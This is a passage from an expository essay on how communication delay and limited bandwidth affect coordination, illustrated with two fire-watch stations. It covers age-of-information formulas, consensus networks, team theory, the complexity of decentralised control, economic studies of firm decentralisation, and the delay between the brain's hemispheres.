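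If B reports a wind of 50 and the report takes half an hour to arrive, A's best estimate is 42, because on average about 40 per cent of such a gust will have died away. For a delay of τ, the error of the best estimate has a variance of

σ²(1 − exp(−2τ/T)).

With a delay of six minutes, a tenth of T, the error variance is 18 per cent of σ², so the typical error is 4.3 kilometres an hour. With a delay of half an hour, the variance is 63 per cent of σ² and the typical error is 8.0. With no report, A's staff would write down the average and typically be wrong by 10 kilometres an hour. Ornee and Sun (2019) prove in *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues* that no rule for choosing when to send readings can bring the average error below the level this formula gives for a delay equal to the transmission time.

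The formula assumes that B's reading is exact. The table shows what happens when B can send only a few bits per reading. It assumes the best possible coding, in which each extra bit cuts the variance of the report's own error to a quarter.

| Bits in the report | Error after 6 minutes, as a share of σ² | Error after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 72% |
| 2 | 23% | 66% |
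| 4 | 18% | 63% |
| No limit | 18% | 63% |

Four bits are almost as good as a million. With a half-hour delay, even the second bit hardly matters.

Staff who leave B's figure on the map make larger errors than those who use the formula. Their error has a variance of 2σ²(1 − exp(−τ/T)), which exceeds σ² after about 42 minutes, and from then on they would do better to replace the reading with the average. To avoid this, they need to know when B took the reading and how quickly the wind changes, both of which take very few bits to record. This doesn't settle whether A's staff should act on such an estimate or leave the decision to B.

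### Why sending more can make the map older

B's staff might try to keep A's map fresh by reporting as often as they can. Engineers measure freshness by the age of information, which is the time since the sender made the newest report that has arrived. If the newest report A has received was made at 11:50, the age at noon is ten minutes. The age rises steadily and drops whenever a newer report arrives.

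Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser worked out the average age for a simple queue in 2012. Reports originate at random times, take a random time to transmit and go out in the order in which they were made. Let S be the average transmission time and ρ the load, meaning the fraction of the time that the link is busy. The average age is

S × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

The 1/ρ term is large when B rarely reports, and the last term is large when reports queue. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, put the best load at about 0.53, so the link should be idle 47 per cent of the time. A network manager who aimed to carry the most reports, or to deliver each one fastest, would get a staler map. The link carries the most reports when it is nearly always busy and delivers each one fastest when it is nearly always idle, as *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information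 and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) points out.

The queue does so much damage because old reports hold up new ones. B's staff can instead keep only the newest waiting report. The table compares the two rules when reports take a minute to send on average, using formulas from Yates and colleagues.

| Load offered to the link | Average age if every report waits its turn | Average age if a new report replaces the one waiting |
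|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0 minutes | 11.0 minutes |
| 53% | 3.5 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 80% | 5.5 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 95% | 20.1 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

With replacement, more frequent reports no longer make the map older. Whether B's staff should also interrupt a report that is already going out depends on how transmission times vary. The table assumes that the time a report still needs doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. In that case interrupting always helps, and at 80 per cent load it lowers the average age from 2.6 minutes to 2.25. If every report takes exactly a minute, interrupting can make the map older. If B's staff always interrupt a report when they have a newer one, the average age is lowest, at 2.7 minutes, when they write one report a minute. At five a minute, fewer than one report in a hundred gets through, and the average age is about half an hour.

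If B's staff can tell when each report arrives, they can immediately take and send a new reading. When reports take exactly a minute to arrive, this gives an average age of 1.5 minutes, the lowest possible in this model. Replacing older reports with newer ones suits wind readings, because the latest reading makes earlier ones nearly worthless. It would be dangerous for a log of crew movements, because each entry is about a different crew.

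### How many bits a growing error needs

The wind tends to return to its average, which limits A's error even if B never reports, but fires have no such tendency. Suppose the burning area on the eastern slope doubles every hour, give or take 5 hectares. An error of one hectare in A's figure now will grow to two hectares in an hour and four in two hours. Yates and colleagues note that errors level off as information ages in stable systems but grow exponentially in unstable ones. In this example, even if A's figure was exact five hours ago, the area burning now could be anywhere within a range of 310 hectares.

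To see how many bits B must send, suppose A's staff know that the area lies within a range w hectares wide. An hour later, that range has grown to 2w + 10 hectares. With n bits, B can tell them which of 2ⁿ equal slices of the range contains the area, which narrows the range to (2w + 10)/2ⁿ hectares.

With one bit an hour, the new width is w + 5, so A's uncertainty grows by 5 hectares every hour for as long as the fire burns. One bit is only enough to cancel the doubling, so the uncertainty from the fire's random changes accumulates. With two bits, the range settles at 5 hectares after each report, and with three, at 1.7 hectares. Even with unlimited bits, the range grows back to 10 hectares before the next report, because nobody can report the coming hour's random changes in advance.

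This is a case of the data-rate theorem from control theory. If the errors in several quantities are multiplied by different factors at each step, the number of bits per step must exceed the sum of log₂ of all the factors above one. Suppose A also tracks the number of residents calling for help, and an error in that figure grows by half every hour. The minimum rises from 1 bit an hour to 1 + log₂ 1.5, or about 1.6. Tracking the wind adds nothing to the minimum because errors in the wind estimate shrink by themselves.

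These minimums are far below the radio link's 1,000 bits per second. An error would have to double a thousand times a second to need the link's full capacity. However, the theorem only gives the condition for keeping the error within some limit, which may be far too wide for a crew chief, and it assumes that every bit arrives.

Adding bits to each report can't make up for losing too many reports. Suppose the radio loses each hourly report with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of losing k reports in a row is pᵏ, while the squared error grows as 4ᵏ. If p is a quarter or more, the average squared error grows without bound, even if each report that gets through is perfect. Sending two short reports an hour would then be better than sending one long one.

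### Observers who cannot confer

A's staff may depend on many lookouts, none of whom sees the eastern slope clearly. Toby Berger and his colleagues modeled this with a chief executive who is too busy to read much. Many agents observe the same thing with independent errors, and together they can send the executive only R bits per second. The researchers asked how much accuracy is lost if the agents can't talk to one another first.

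If agents can pool their observations, a large enough group can average away its errors and send one good description. For facts that come from a fixed list, such as whether each of several bridges is open, the total communication rate R then needs only to exceed the information in the facts. Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan (1996), in *The CEO Problem*, proved that if the agents are isolated, no finite R lets them make the error arbitrarily small, even if there are infinitely many of them.

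How much accuracy the parts lose through isolation depends on what they observe. *The Non-Regular CEO Problem* (2014) compares the known cases. For facts from a fixed list, the error still falls exponentially as R grows. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, the mean squared error falls only as 1/R, a result from Viswanathan and Berger's *The Quadratic Gaussian CEO Problem* (1997). For quantities with sharp limits, such as uniformly distributed values or a set of probabilities, it falls as 1/R².

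The table shows how severe the 1/R law is. Its values come from a formula Yasutada Oohama published in 1998 for infinitely many observers, each with errors as large as the variation in the quantity they observe.

| Remaining error, as a share of σ² | Bits per reading if the observers pool first | Total bits per reading if they can't confer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 75 |
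| 0.1% | 5.0 | 726 |

Observers who pool their readings before reporting need 1.7 more bits to cut the error by a factor of ten, while isolated observers eventually need ten times as many bits as before. A lone lookout can't tell how much of a reading is fire and how much is drifting smoke, so much of each report describes the lookout's own mistakes. A group can remove most of those mistakes by pooling its readings before radioing a report.

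If A needs only a rough picture, the lookouts can work in isolation, as the top row shows. Isolation becomes a problem when A must make full use of many lookouts. *The Price of Distributed* (2022), one of several later studies of this loss, reports that the extra rate typically grows in proportion to the number of observers. Kostina (2019), in *Fundamental limits of distributed tracking*, extends the problem to a quantity that the receiver must keep estimating as it changes.

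If the lookouts on the eastern slope can easily reach each other by handheld radio, they should combine their readings and send one summary over the ridge. Pooling the readings takes time, and if the fire is moving fast, the delay may add more error than pooling removes. Pooling also doesn't remove errors that all the lookouts share.

### Sending only surprises

Stations can also save bits by not sending what the other side can predict. Suppose crew 3 leaves camp at ten o'clock and walks along the ridge trail at four kilometres an hour. Staff at both stations move its marker at that speed. B's staff, who can see the crew, radio A only if the crew is more than 500 metres from its marker. If the crew stays within that distance, they send nothing. The crew's position on A's map is never more than 500 metres out, except while a correction is on its way.

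Ornee and Sun show that a rule of this kind is the best possible for a quantity like the wind when the link can carry one reading at a time. The sender waits until the last reading has arrived, then sends a new one as soon as the receiver's error reaches a certain threshold. This leaves the link idle when little has changed. Minimizing age, by contrast, treats a ten-minute-old reading the same whether the weather since then has been calm or stormy. In 1999, Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson calculated that, for a random walk and a link without delay, a threshold gives a third of the average squared error that the same number of evenly spaced messages would give.

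For this to work, B's staff must know where A's marker is. They have to repeat A's prediction using only what A has received, even though they have better information. If a correction is lost and B's staff don't find out, they will compare the crew's position with a marker that isn't on A's map. Ornee and Sun avoid this problem by assuming that every delivery is acknowledged instantly.

B's staff should also send a short "nothing new" message at fixed times. This takes few bits, and without it A's staff could assume the crew is on schedule when a mast has broken. If A's handbook gives a different walking speed for the crew than B's, the two markers will drift apart even if every message arrives.

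*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned version of this idea. Simulated robots, usually two to four, searched a maze for a hidden target. Each had a forward-facing camera, built its own overhead map and could exchange 4 to 128 bits per step with robots in range. The researchers trained a network in each robot to predict its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. They also trained the robots to send messages that carried as much information as possible about what the partner would observe next, beyond what the partner already had, with a penalty for every bit.

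At 128 bits per step, robots using learned messages found the target in 73.5 per cent of trials, compared with 67.6 per cent for robots that broadcast everything. When the researchers cut the link to 4 bits, which allows only 16 different messages, success fell to 64.4 per cent with learned messages and 28.6 per cent with broadcasting. The robots sent most at junctions and from deep inside long dead ends, where a partner was likely to expect a way through. In another test, the researchers replaced a message with one that robots had previously used for a false target. The receiving robot, which had little way to check such a short message, changed course towards the false target.

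The results support the use of prediction on narrow links, but the comparison at 4 bits somewhat favors the learned system, because full broadcasting wasn't designed for such a narrow link. The learned system also did better at 128 bits, so its advantage doesn't come from compression alone. The experiments took place only in simulation, as did much related work on vehicles. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that testing remains concentrated in simulations, selected benchmarks and offline trials.

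A system that can send only a few messages must also choose when to send them, such as whether to save them for moments of doubt. Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam (2026), in *Early to Share, Late to Save*, studied two simulated agents that followed written directions through photographed buildings. One walked the whole route, while the other started halfway along it. Each could send three messages per trip.

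The researchers first ran the agents without messages and marked each step where one agent chose wrongly and its partner chose correctly. They then trained a small network, the gate, to recognize these steps and send a message when one occurred. The gate sent most of its messages in the first three steps, and it sent more often when the agent was confident. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the agents' internal states at each step and added up the increase in similarity over the trip.

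| When the agents sent their messages | Increase in similarity, unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.016 |
| When most uncertain | 0.017 |
| At random steps | 0.020 |
| When the trained gate chose | 0.072 |
| At every step until the messages ran out | 0.078 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents should synchronize early and then work independently. An early message has longer to influence the receiver's later states. But the last row is also limited to three messages, although the paper elsewhere calls it unconstrained. Using up the messages at the start worked slightly better than the trained gate, so the experiment supports early sending but doesn't show that training is needed. The gate's training is also odd because it marks the steps where an agent needed help, but makes that same agent send at those steps.

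The greater similarity didn't help the agents find their way. In unfamiliar buildings, the agent with the full route succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time with the gate and 8.7 per cent with no messages. An agent trained alone succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time, although the researchers write that the gated agent beat it. All three figures are within the variation between runs. The researchers concede that two agents can become alike by being wrong in the same way, and suggest that messages may help only agents that are already competent. Until someone tests that, the only evidence for communicating early is that the agents became more similar.

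### Averaging with neighbours

Ten stations around a mountain may have no central station to report to. Suppose each has its own estimate of how fast the fire is spreading and keeps moving it towards the estimates of the stations it can reach. If xᵢ is station i's estimate, it changes at the rate

Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where the sum covers all of i's neighbours j. As long as the links connect all the stations, directly or through others, every estimate approaches the average of the starting ones. No station has to know how many others there are.

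Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray showed in 2004 how the speed of this process and the delay it can tolerate depend on the network's layout. They used the network's Laplacian, a table with a row and a column for each station. The diagonal entries give each station's number of neighbours, and the others are −1 for linked pairs and 0 for unlinked pairs. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which one pattern of disagreement, such as high estimates in the north and low ones in the south, dies away. The smallest is always zero, because it corresponds to full agreement, which leaves nothing to correct. The second smallest, λ₂, sets the speed of the process because it is the rate for the pattern that fades most slowly.

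If every estimate in the formula is out of date by τ, the stations keep correcting differences that no longer exist. With a long enough delay, they overshoot by more each time and never agree. Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that the stations reach agreement only if τ is less than π/(2λₙ), where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue.

The table compares three ways of linking ten stations. The unit of time is one hour, so a station with a single neighbour would close the gap at an initial rate of 100 per cent an hour. The third column assumes no delay.

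| Layout | λ₂ | Time until 1 per cent of the disagreement is left | λₙ | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 10 links | 0.38 | 12 hours | 4 | 0.39 hours (24 minutes) |
| Star, 9 links | 1 | 4.6 hours | 10 | 0.16 hours (9 minutes) |
| Every pair linked, 45 links | 10 | 28 minutes | 10 | 0.16 hours (9 minutes) |

The star is faster because news passes between any two stations in at most two steps. It tolerates less delay because the central station responds to nine others at once. If their values are all higher than its own, its value rises nine times as fast as it would with one neighbour, and it keeps rising after it has passed theirs because it is still responding to old reports.

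A station can tolerate more delay by adjusting its estimate more slowly. If the star's stations adjust at 40 per cent of the original rate, the star tolerates 24 minutes of delay, the same as the ring, but its speed falls to 0.40, compared with the ring's 0.38. The star therefore has almost no advantage on slow links. Linking every pair of stations does help, but it needs 45 links. Rings also become much slower as they grow, and a ring of a hundred stations would need about 49 days to do what a ring of ten does in 12 hours. A star of a hundred would be as fast as a star of ten, but it would tolerate less than a minute of delay.

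The limit on delay applies only if a station's own estimate in the formula is as old as its neighbours'. That is realistic if a station takes time to process its own readings, or if its staff compare figures from the same moment. If each station uses its current estimate and only the neighbours' figures are old, the stations reach agreement with any fixed delay. But the value they agree on is no longer the true average, because well-connected stations count for more. In the star with a delay of one hour, the central station's starting estimate would have a weight of 36 per cent instead of 10.

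## How much the parts should decide for themselves: theory and the record of large organisations

Better reports improve each station's picture of the fire, but someone still has to give the orders. Each station could decide for its own slope, or both could report to a regional centre and follow its instructions. The centre can coordinate the stations' plans, but each station knows more about conditions on its own slope.

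Economists have studied this choice since the 1950s as part of team theory. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who founded the field, described a team as a group of people who want the same thing but have different information and make different decisions. They asked what each member should know and what rule each should follow. A small made-up example with the two stations shows what the choice depends on.

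### Two halves of one firebreak

Suppose A and B each cut half of a firebreak, and the halves should meet on the ridge. The stations agreed on a line beforehand, but the wind has shifted since. The best place for A's half is now θ₁ north of the line, in hundreds of metres, and the best place for B's half is θ₂ north of it. Both have an average of zero and a variance of σ², and they vary independently. The stations actually cut at a₁ and a₂, and the loss is

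(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + β(a₁ − a₂)².

The first two terms measure how badly each half suits its own slope, and the last measures the gap between the halves, weighted by β. If both stations ignore the wind and keep to the agreed line, the average loss is 2σ². All later average losses are divided by this figure, so keeping to the agreed line scores 1.

Suppose that, given the wind, A's half should be 300 metres north of the line and B's half should be on it, and that β is 1. If each station cuts where its own slope needs it, the loss is 9, all of it from the gap between the halves. Someone who knew both needs would put A's half 200 metres north and B's half 100 metres north, for a loss of 3. A's staff don't know what B needs, but they know that B cuts on the line on average. They therefore minimise (a₁ − θ₁)² + βa₁², which gives a₁ = θ₁/(1 + β), and cut 150 metres north, for a loss of 4.5.

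Stations that decide alone in this way have an average loss of β/(1 + β), or 0.5 when β is 1. A centre with perfect, instant information would have a loss of β/(1 + 2β), or 0.33.

The centre's information is old, however. By the time its orders reach the crews, the reports behind them account for only a share r of the variance. For conditions that drift like the wind in the previous section, r = exp(−2τ/T), where τ is the time from observation to order and T is the memory time. The centre can't respond to the rest, so its loss is

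(1 − r) + rβ/(1 + 2β).

The centre therefore does better than stations deciding alone only if r is greater than (1 + 2β)/(1 + β)². When β is 1, the threshold is 0.75. With a memory time of one hour, the centre then has 8.6 minutes to receive the reports and get its orders back to the crews. When β is 4, the threshold is 0.36 and the centre has 31 minutes. Even when β is 100, so that a gap matters a hundred times as much as a poor fit, the centre has only about two hours.

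There is also a mixed rule. The stations exchange reports, and both work out where a centre with those reports would have put the two halves. Each station then adjusts its own half for what it has seen since, moving it by 1/(1 + β) of the unexpected change. The loss is

rβ/(1 + 2β) + (1 − r)β/(1 + β).

The mixed rule is never worse than either alternative, because it handles the old information as well as the centre does and the new information as well as a station on its own does. The table assumes a memory time of one hour. Stations that decide alone lose 0.50 when β is 1 and 0.80 when β is 4, whatever the delay.

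| Delay | Centre, β = 1 | Mixed rule, β = 1 | Centre, β = 4 | Mixed rule, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 6 minutes | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 hours | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

A centre that decides from reports two hours old does hardly better than following the original plan. The mixed rule does as well as the table shows only if both stations start from the same old reports, as they had to when they predicted crew 3's position on the ridge trail.

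A centre can follow local conditions more closely than the people who see them. When β is 4, a station deciding alone moves its half by only a fifth of what its slope requires, because it must assume that the other half will stay on the line. A fully informed centre moves it by five-ninths, because it can move the other half too. This helps to explain a result in *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Matouschek, Dessein and Alonso, 2015) about firms with several divisions. A centralised firm can adapt better to local conditions than a decentralised one, even if local managers know more about those conditions and have almost no conflicts of interest.

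Keeping to an agreed plan also has a merit, which is that it needs no communication. In *Adaptive Organizations*, Dessein and Santos (2006) compare organisations that have employees keep to such a plan with ones that let them adapt to local information. They find that extensive specialisation leads organisations to ignore local knowledge. The firebreak shows one way this can happen. If ten crews each cut a piece, a crew in the middle has two joins to match. When β is 1 and it decides alone, it should follow only a third of what its own ground needs, instead of the half that would be right with one join.

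An organisation can also mix the two by task. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) concludes that when attention is scarce, it is best to coordinate a few tasks through communication and leave the others to the plan. On a poor link, the stations might discuss only the firebreak and set meal times and shift changes in advance.

### Stations with their own ends

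The mixed rule relies on team theory's assumptions that the stations share a goal and report honestly. If each station cares only about its own slope, it cuts exactly where that slope needs it. The average loss is then 1 when β is 1, which is no better than the plan, and four times the plan's loss when β is 4. Partial selfishness does less harm. Stations that count only half the loss from the gap lose 0.56 instead of 0.50 when β is 1, and 0.89 instead of 0.80 when β is 4.

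Letting the centre decide doesn't remove the problem, because the centre relies on the stations' reports. In the earlier example, an honest report of 300 metres gets A's half moved by 200. If A's staff want the full 300, they can report 450. B's staff can respond by exaggerating in the other direction. If A reports 600 metres north and B reports 300 metres south, the centre orders exactly what each station wanted, and the 300-metre gap returns. A centre that expects this will discount the reports, including the honest ones.

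Matouschek, Alonso and Dessein (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, analyse a firm in which self-interested division managers exchange messages that cost nothing and that nobody can check. In their model, a greater need for coordination improves communication between the managers but worsens their communication with headquarters. Decentralisation can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important. The firebreak example suggests why communication with headquarters gets worse. The more weight the centre gives to the gap, the further it pulls each half from where its station wants it, so when β is 4, A's staff would have to report 540 metres to get the 300 they want.

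Headquarters can still be useful. Matouschek and colleagues also find that managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other, so it can know more about local conditions than any of them without observing anything itself. Putting one division in charge of the others is best when that division has more private information, its managers' bias is small and the need for coordination is large. If A had the better view and B's staff trusted it, A could direct both crews.

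The firebreak model also treats the two slopes as independent. When the same wind blows over both, each station can infer something about the other's conditions from its own. With a correlation of one half and β at 1, the loss from deciding alone falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The centre then has only 6.7 minutes, rather than 8.6, to do better than the stations.

### Why the best rules are hard to find

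The firebreak problem has a neat solution partly because nothing one station does changes what the other sees. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem in which the first party's action does change what the second sees. In a version for the ridge, A's crew cuts first. Given the ground, the natural end point for its half is typically 500 metres north or south of the summit. The crew can move the end, but moving it 500 metres is considered as bad as leaving a gap of 100 metres. B's crew then has to meet that end, but sees it only through smoke, with a typical error of 100 metres.

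All the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and all the losses are squares. The best rules for such problems are usually simple proportions, as in the firebreak model. Here the best proportional rules have an average loss of 0.96, where 1 is the loss from a 100-metre gap. A's crew can do much better by always finishing exactly 500 metres north or south of the summit, whichever is nearer to the end point that the ground suggests. B's crew can then tell through the smoke which one A's crew chose, and the average loss falls to 0.40. Because A's crew communicates through where it cuts, good rules are much harder to find. Researchers later found better rules, but decades of work did not produce the exact optimum.

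The difficulty also grows quickly with the length of the operation. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; the proof dates from the early 2000s) consider agents that share a goal and act over a limited number of steps. At each step, every agent makes its own observation and chooses an action according to a rule based on everything it has observed so far. A planner who knows how the world works has to find the best set of rules in advance.

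Even a small case allows an enormous number of rules. Suppose each station makes one yes-or-no observation an hour for ten hours and chooses between two actions after each one. During the night it may face 2,046 different histories of observations, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible rule books, a number with 616 digits. A single decision maker who sees only part of the world can reduce each history to an estimate of the current situation and plan from that. Two stations can't do this so easily, because A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen, and A's staff don't know what B has seen.

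Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for the complexity class NEXP even with only two agents. This means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time, which grows only as a power of the problem's size. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 raised to an exponential. With a single agent, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case if the agent has a partial view, and polynomial time if it sees everything.

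Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one square on a large grid and has to choose a tile for it without knowing the other's square. A referee checks only those two tiles. They must match if the squares are the same, and fit together if the squares are neighbours. The agents can be certain of passing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. On a grid with 1,024 squares to a side, the agents learn their positions in 40 steps, but the planner has to solve a puzzle of more than a million squares.

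The problem is just as hard even when the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole situation, so that the group has distributed knowledge of it. Bernstein and colleagues proved this for three or more agents, and the later journal version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* extended the result to two. When the number of steps is unlimited, no method can find the exact best rules in every case, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) presents a method that gets within any chosen margin of the best in finite time.

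Dividing the work well can make planning easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem falls to the easier class NP if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world, its observations concern only that part, and the agents' observations together reveal the whole situation. Adding a clear goal state to the general problem makes it no easier, so it may be more useful to give A and B separate slopes than a precise common target. These results describe the worst cases, and many real problems have some structure that makes them easier. Even so, large organisations all rely on general principles rather than calculating their best rules.

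### Hayek's argument and mission command

*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) traces the case for local decisions to a dispute about socialism. Oskar Lange argued in 1936 that a central planner could do better than a market, partly through better coordination. A planner could, for example, set prices that included the harm a factory did to its neighbours. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that nobody could gather everything people knew about their local circumstances, so letting them act on that knowledge was more efficient.

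In Hayek's account, people still need coordination, and prices provide it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world use less without having to know about the closure. A price is a very short message, so it suits a narrow link, but it has to exist and be current. Nobody trades the gap in a firebreak, so A's crew can't learn from a price that the gap is growing.

Many armies teach a principle called mission command. A commander states the purpose of an operation and its limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. If the situation changes and they can't reach the commander, they are supposed to depart from the plan in whatever way best serves the purpose. This resembles the mixed rule, with the commander's intent as the old shared picture and the subordinate's judgement as the fresh correction. Armies have reason to favour mission command because orders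 go out of date quickly in battle and the enemy tries to cut communications. But they can hardly test it by experiment, since nobody can repeat a battle under a different system of command.

The main objection to both positions is that local units may pursue their own ends. A plant manager may protect a project that the company should close, and an officer may spare his own unit at a neighbour's expense. Prices can reduce this problem by making people pay for what they use. Armies rely on training and discipline, which take years to build. Without such measures, local decisions may lead to the same result as with the two selfish stations, where even a rigid plan does better.

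### The telegraph and the price of cotton

In the 1860s, merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to spinners. They had to guess the Liverpool price from news that had crossed the Atlantic by steamship. Engineers completed a lasting telegraph cable on 28 July 1866, after almost ten years of failed attempts. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used newspapers from both cities to compare the year before the cable with the year after, 604 working days in all. The newspapers gave prices for the same grade of cotton in each city and the age of the latest news from the other side. Merchants could not have prepared for the cable, because its completion date depended on weather and technical luck.

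| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of news from Liverpool, working days | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Exports from New York to Liverpool, bales | 460 | 632 |

The average price difference fell by 35 per cent and its variance by 93 per cent. The American Civil War had ended three months before the period began, so cotton supplies were still disrupted, and the threat of a war in Europe stopped exports for about four weeks in May 1866. About two thirds of the fall in variance remained after leaving out those weeks and adjusting for transport costs and supply.

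Smaller changes in delay had similar effects. Before the cable, the weather made some steamships faster than others, and afterwards the cable sometimes failed for a few days. In both periods, the variance was higher when the news was older. Overall, each extra day of delay was associated with a 23 per cent larger deviation from equal prices.

Steinwender found that the merchants allowed for the age of the last known Liverpool price when they forecast what their cotton would fetch, as A's staff should do with an old wind reading. Even so, she estimates that the faster news the cable brought was worth about 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from smaller swings in the price difference, because merchants could send cotton when spinners needed it most.

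After the cable, exports became both larger and more volatile. The firebreak model would predict this added volatility, because when information is poor, the best forecast stays near the average and so do the decisions based on it. Better information justifies larger adjustments, so the volatility need not mean a loss of control.

The 8 per cent figure depends on a model of supply and demand, and it covers one product over two years. The study measures the value of fresher news when the same independent merchants make the decisions, so it doesn't show whether a company that gets a faster link should move decisions to headquarters.

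### Which technologies move decisions up or down

Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not ask their governments in time. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses them as an example of a job that lost authority as communication became cheaper. Its opposite example is nurses, whose better access to medical information now lets them treat many complaints that once required a doctor.

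In the theory behind these examples, which Luis Garicano published in 2000, an organisation is a way of sharing knowledge. Workers learn to solve common problems and refer rare ones to a manager. Both learning and asking take time and effort. When asking becomes easier, workers refer more problems upwards and decide less themselves, but when information becomes easier to find, they can solve more problems on the spot.

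Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers combined the answers with data on each firm's technology. They used planning software, which gives managers current figures on orders, stocks and machine failures, to represent easier access to information, and intranets, which connect a firm's sites, to represent easier communication.

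Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with planning software, by about 0.19 standard deviations, and less in firms with intranets, by about the same amount. A 20-percentage-point increase in the use of planning software was associated with as much extra autonomy as a 38 per cent increase in the share of graduates. On the factory floor, computer-aided design and manufacturing were associated with more autonomy for workers. The estimated effect of intranets on workers' autonomy was in the expected direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

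Firms choose both their technology and their structure, so these comparisons don't prove that one causes the other. Bloom and colleagues looked for outside influences on the choice of technology. Firms twice as far from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of planning software is based, were about 24 per cent less likely to have such software. They also compared countries with different prices for data lines. Both tests supported the theory, but the researchers admit that these influences predicted the use of technology less strongly than they would like.

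They also considered whether the technologies worked by making coordination easier. If so, the effects should have been stronger in multinationals, in firms spanning several industries, and where the plant was away from headquarters, but they found little sign of this. The study tests a different mechanism from the one behind the gap in the firebreak, and it shows who made the decisions but not whether the firms were better off.

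For the stations, a radio link that carries A's questions to a centre makes central decisions more attractive. The same radio could instead give A's staff more of the whole picture, which would let them decide more for themselves.

### Firms in a recession

When demand collapsed in 1920–21, the chemical company DuPont was losing money on every product except explosives. One senior manager wanted to appoint a "dictator", while another wanted to give more power to the divisions. In September 1921 the company chose the second course and gave each department head full authority over the department's business, subject only to the executive committee. General Motors responded to the same collapse by strengthening its central coordination.

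Aghion and colleagues use a simple model to show why either response can make sense. A plant manager knows more than headquarters but may prefer a less profitable option. Centralising pays if

P(1 − α)k > C,

where P is the chance that headquarters can tell from early results what the manager chose, α is the chance that the manager's favourite option is also the most profitable, k is the loss if it isn't, and C is the cost of monitoring. Suppose α is 0.6, k is 10, C is 1 and P is 0.5. The left side is 2, so centralising pays. A recession may raise k, because local managers resist closures and layoffs, which strengthens the case. But it also makes results harder to interpret. If P falls to 0.2, the left side falls to 0.8 and it is better to leave the decision to the manager.

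To see which effect was stronger in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the researchers studied 1,330 firms in ten countries and 8,800 American plants. They measured how much autonomy plant managers had before the crisis and compared sales growth afterwards. In the international sample, sales in industries where exports fell shrank by 8.2 per cent a year at decentralised firms and 11.8 per cent at centralised ones. Where exports didn't fall, there was practically no difference. Among American plants in the affected industries, the gap was almost the same, at 3.5 percentage points.

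Decentralised firms hadn't grown faster before the crisis, so they probably weren't just better firms. The result also held when the researchers compared plants of the same firm that had different degrees of autonomy. Some other difference between the firms could still explain it. In the American survey, managers answered in 2010 about how things had been in 2005, and what happened in between may have affected their memories.

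The advantage was concentrated in more turbulent industries. The researchers measured turbulence by how many products plants added and dropped, and by swings in share prices. In the firebreak model, larger changes alone would favour neither arrangement, because they raise every loss in proportion, but faster changes favour local decisions. If the memory time falls from an hour to 20 minutes, r falls from 0.82 to 0.55 for a centre with a six-minute delay. That is below the 0.75 the centre needs when β is 1, so the stations would do better on their own.

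Aghion and colleagues caution that decentralisation will be the wrong choice in many environments. Every plant they studied still answered to a headquarters, though managers' freedom over particular decisions varied. The decentralised plants' advantage also faded, and after about five years both groups were growing at similar rates. In the American industries that the recession had hit hardest, centralised plants recovered faster in 2012.

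## What brains show about delay and narrow links

The two halves of a human brain receive different views of the world, control different hands and exchange signals over thin, slow nerve fibres, yet people usually act as one. Whether this suggests that stations on a poor radio link could do the same depends on how slow and narrow the brain's links are.

### How long a signal takes to cross

The main link between the brain's two hemispheres is the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres. In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994) estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel one way along an average insulated fibre between the temporal lobes, which lie behind the ears. That is over twice the round figure for a brain in the earlier table of delays.

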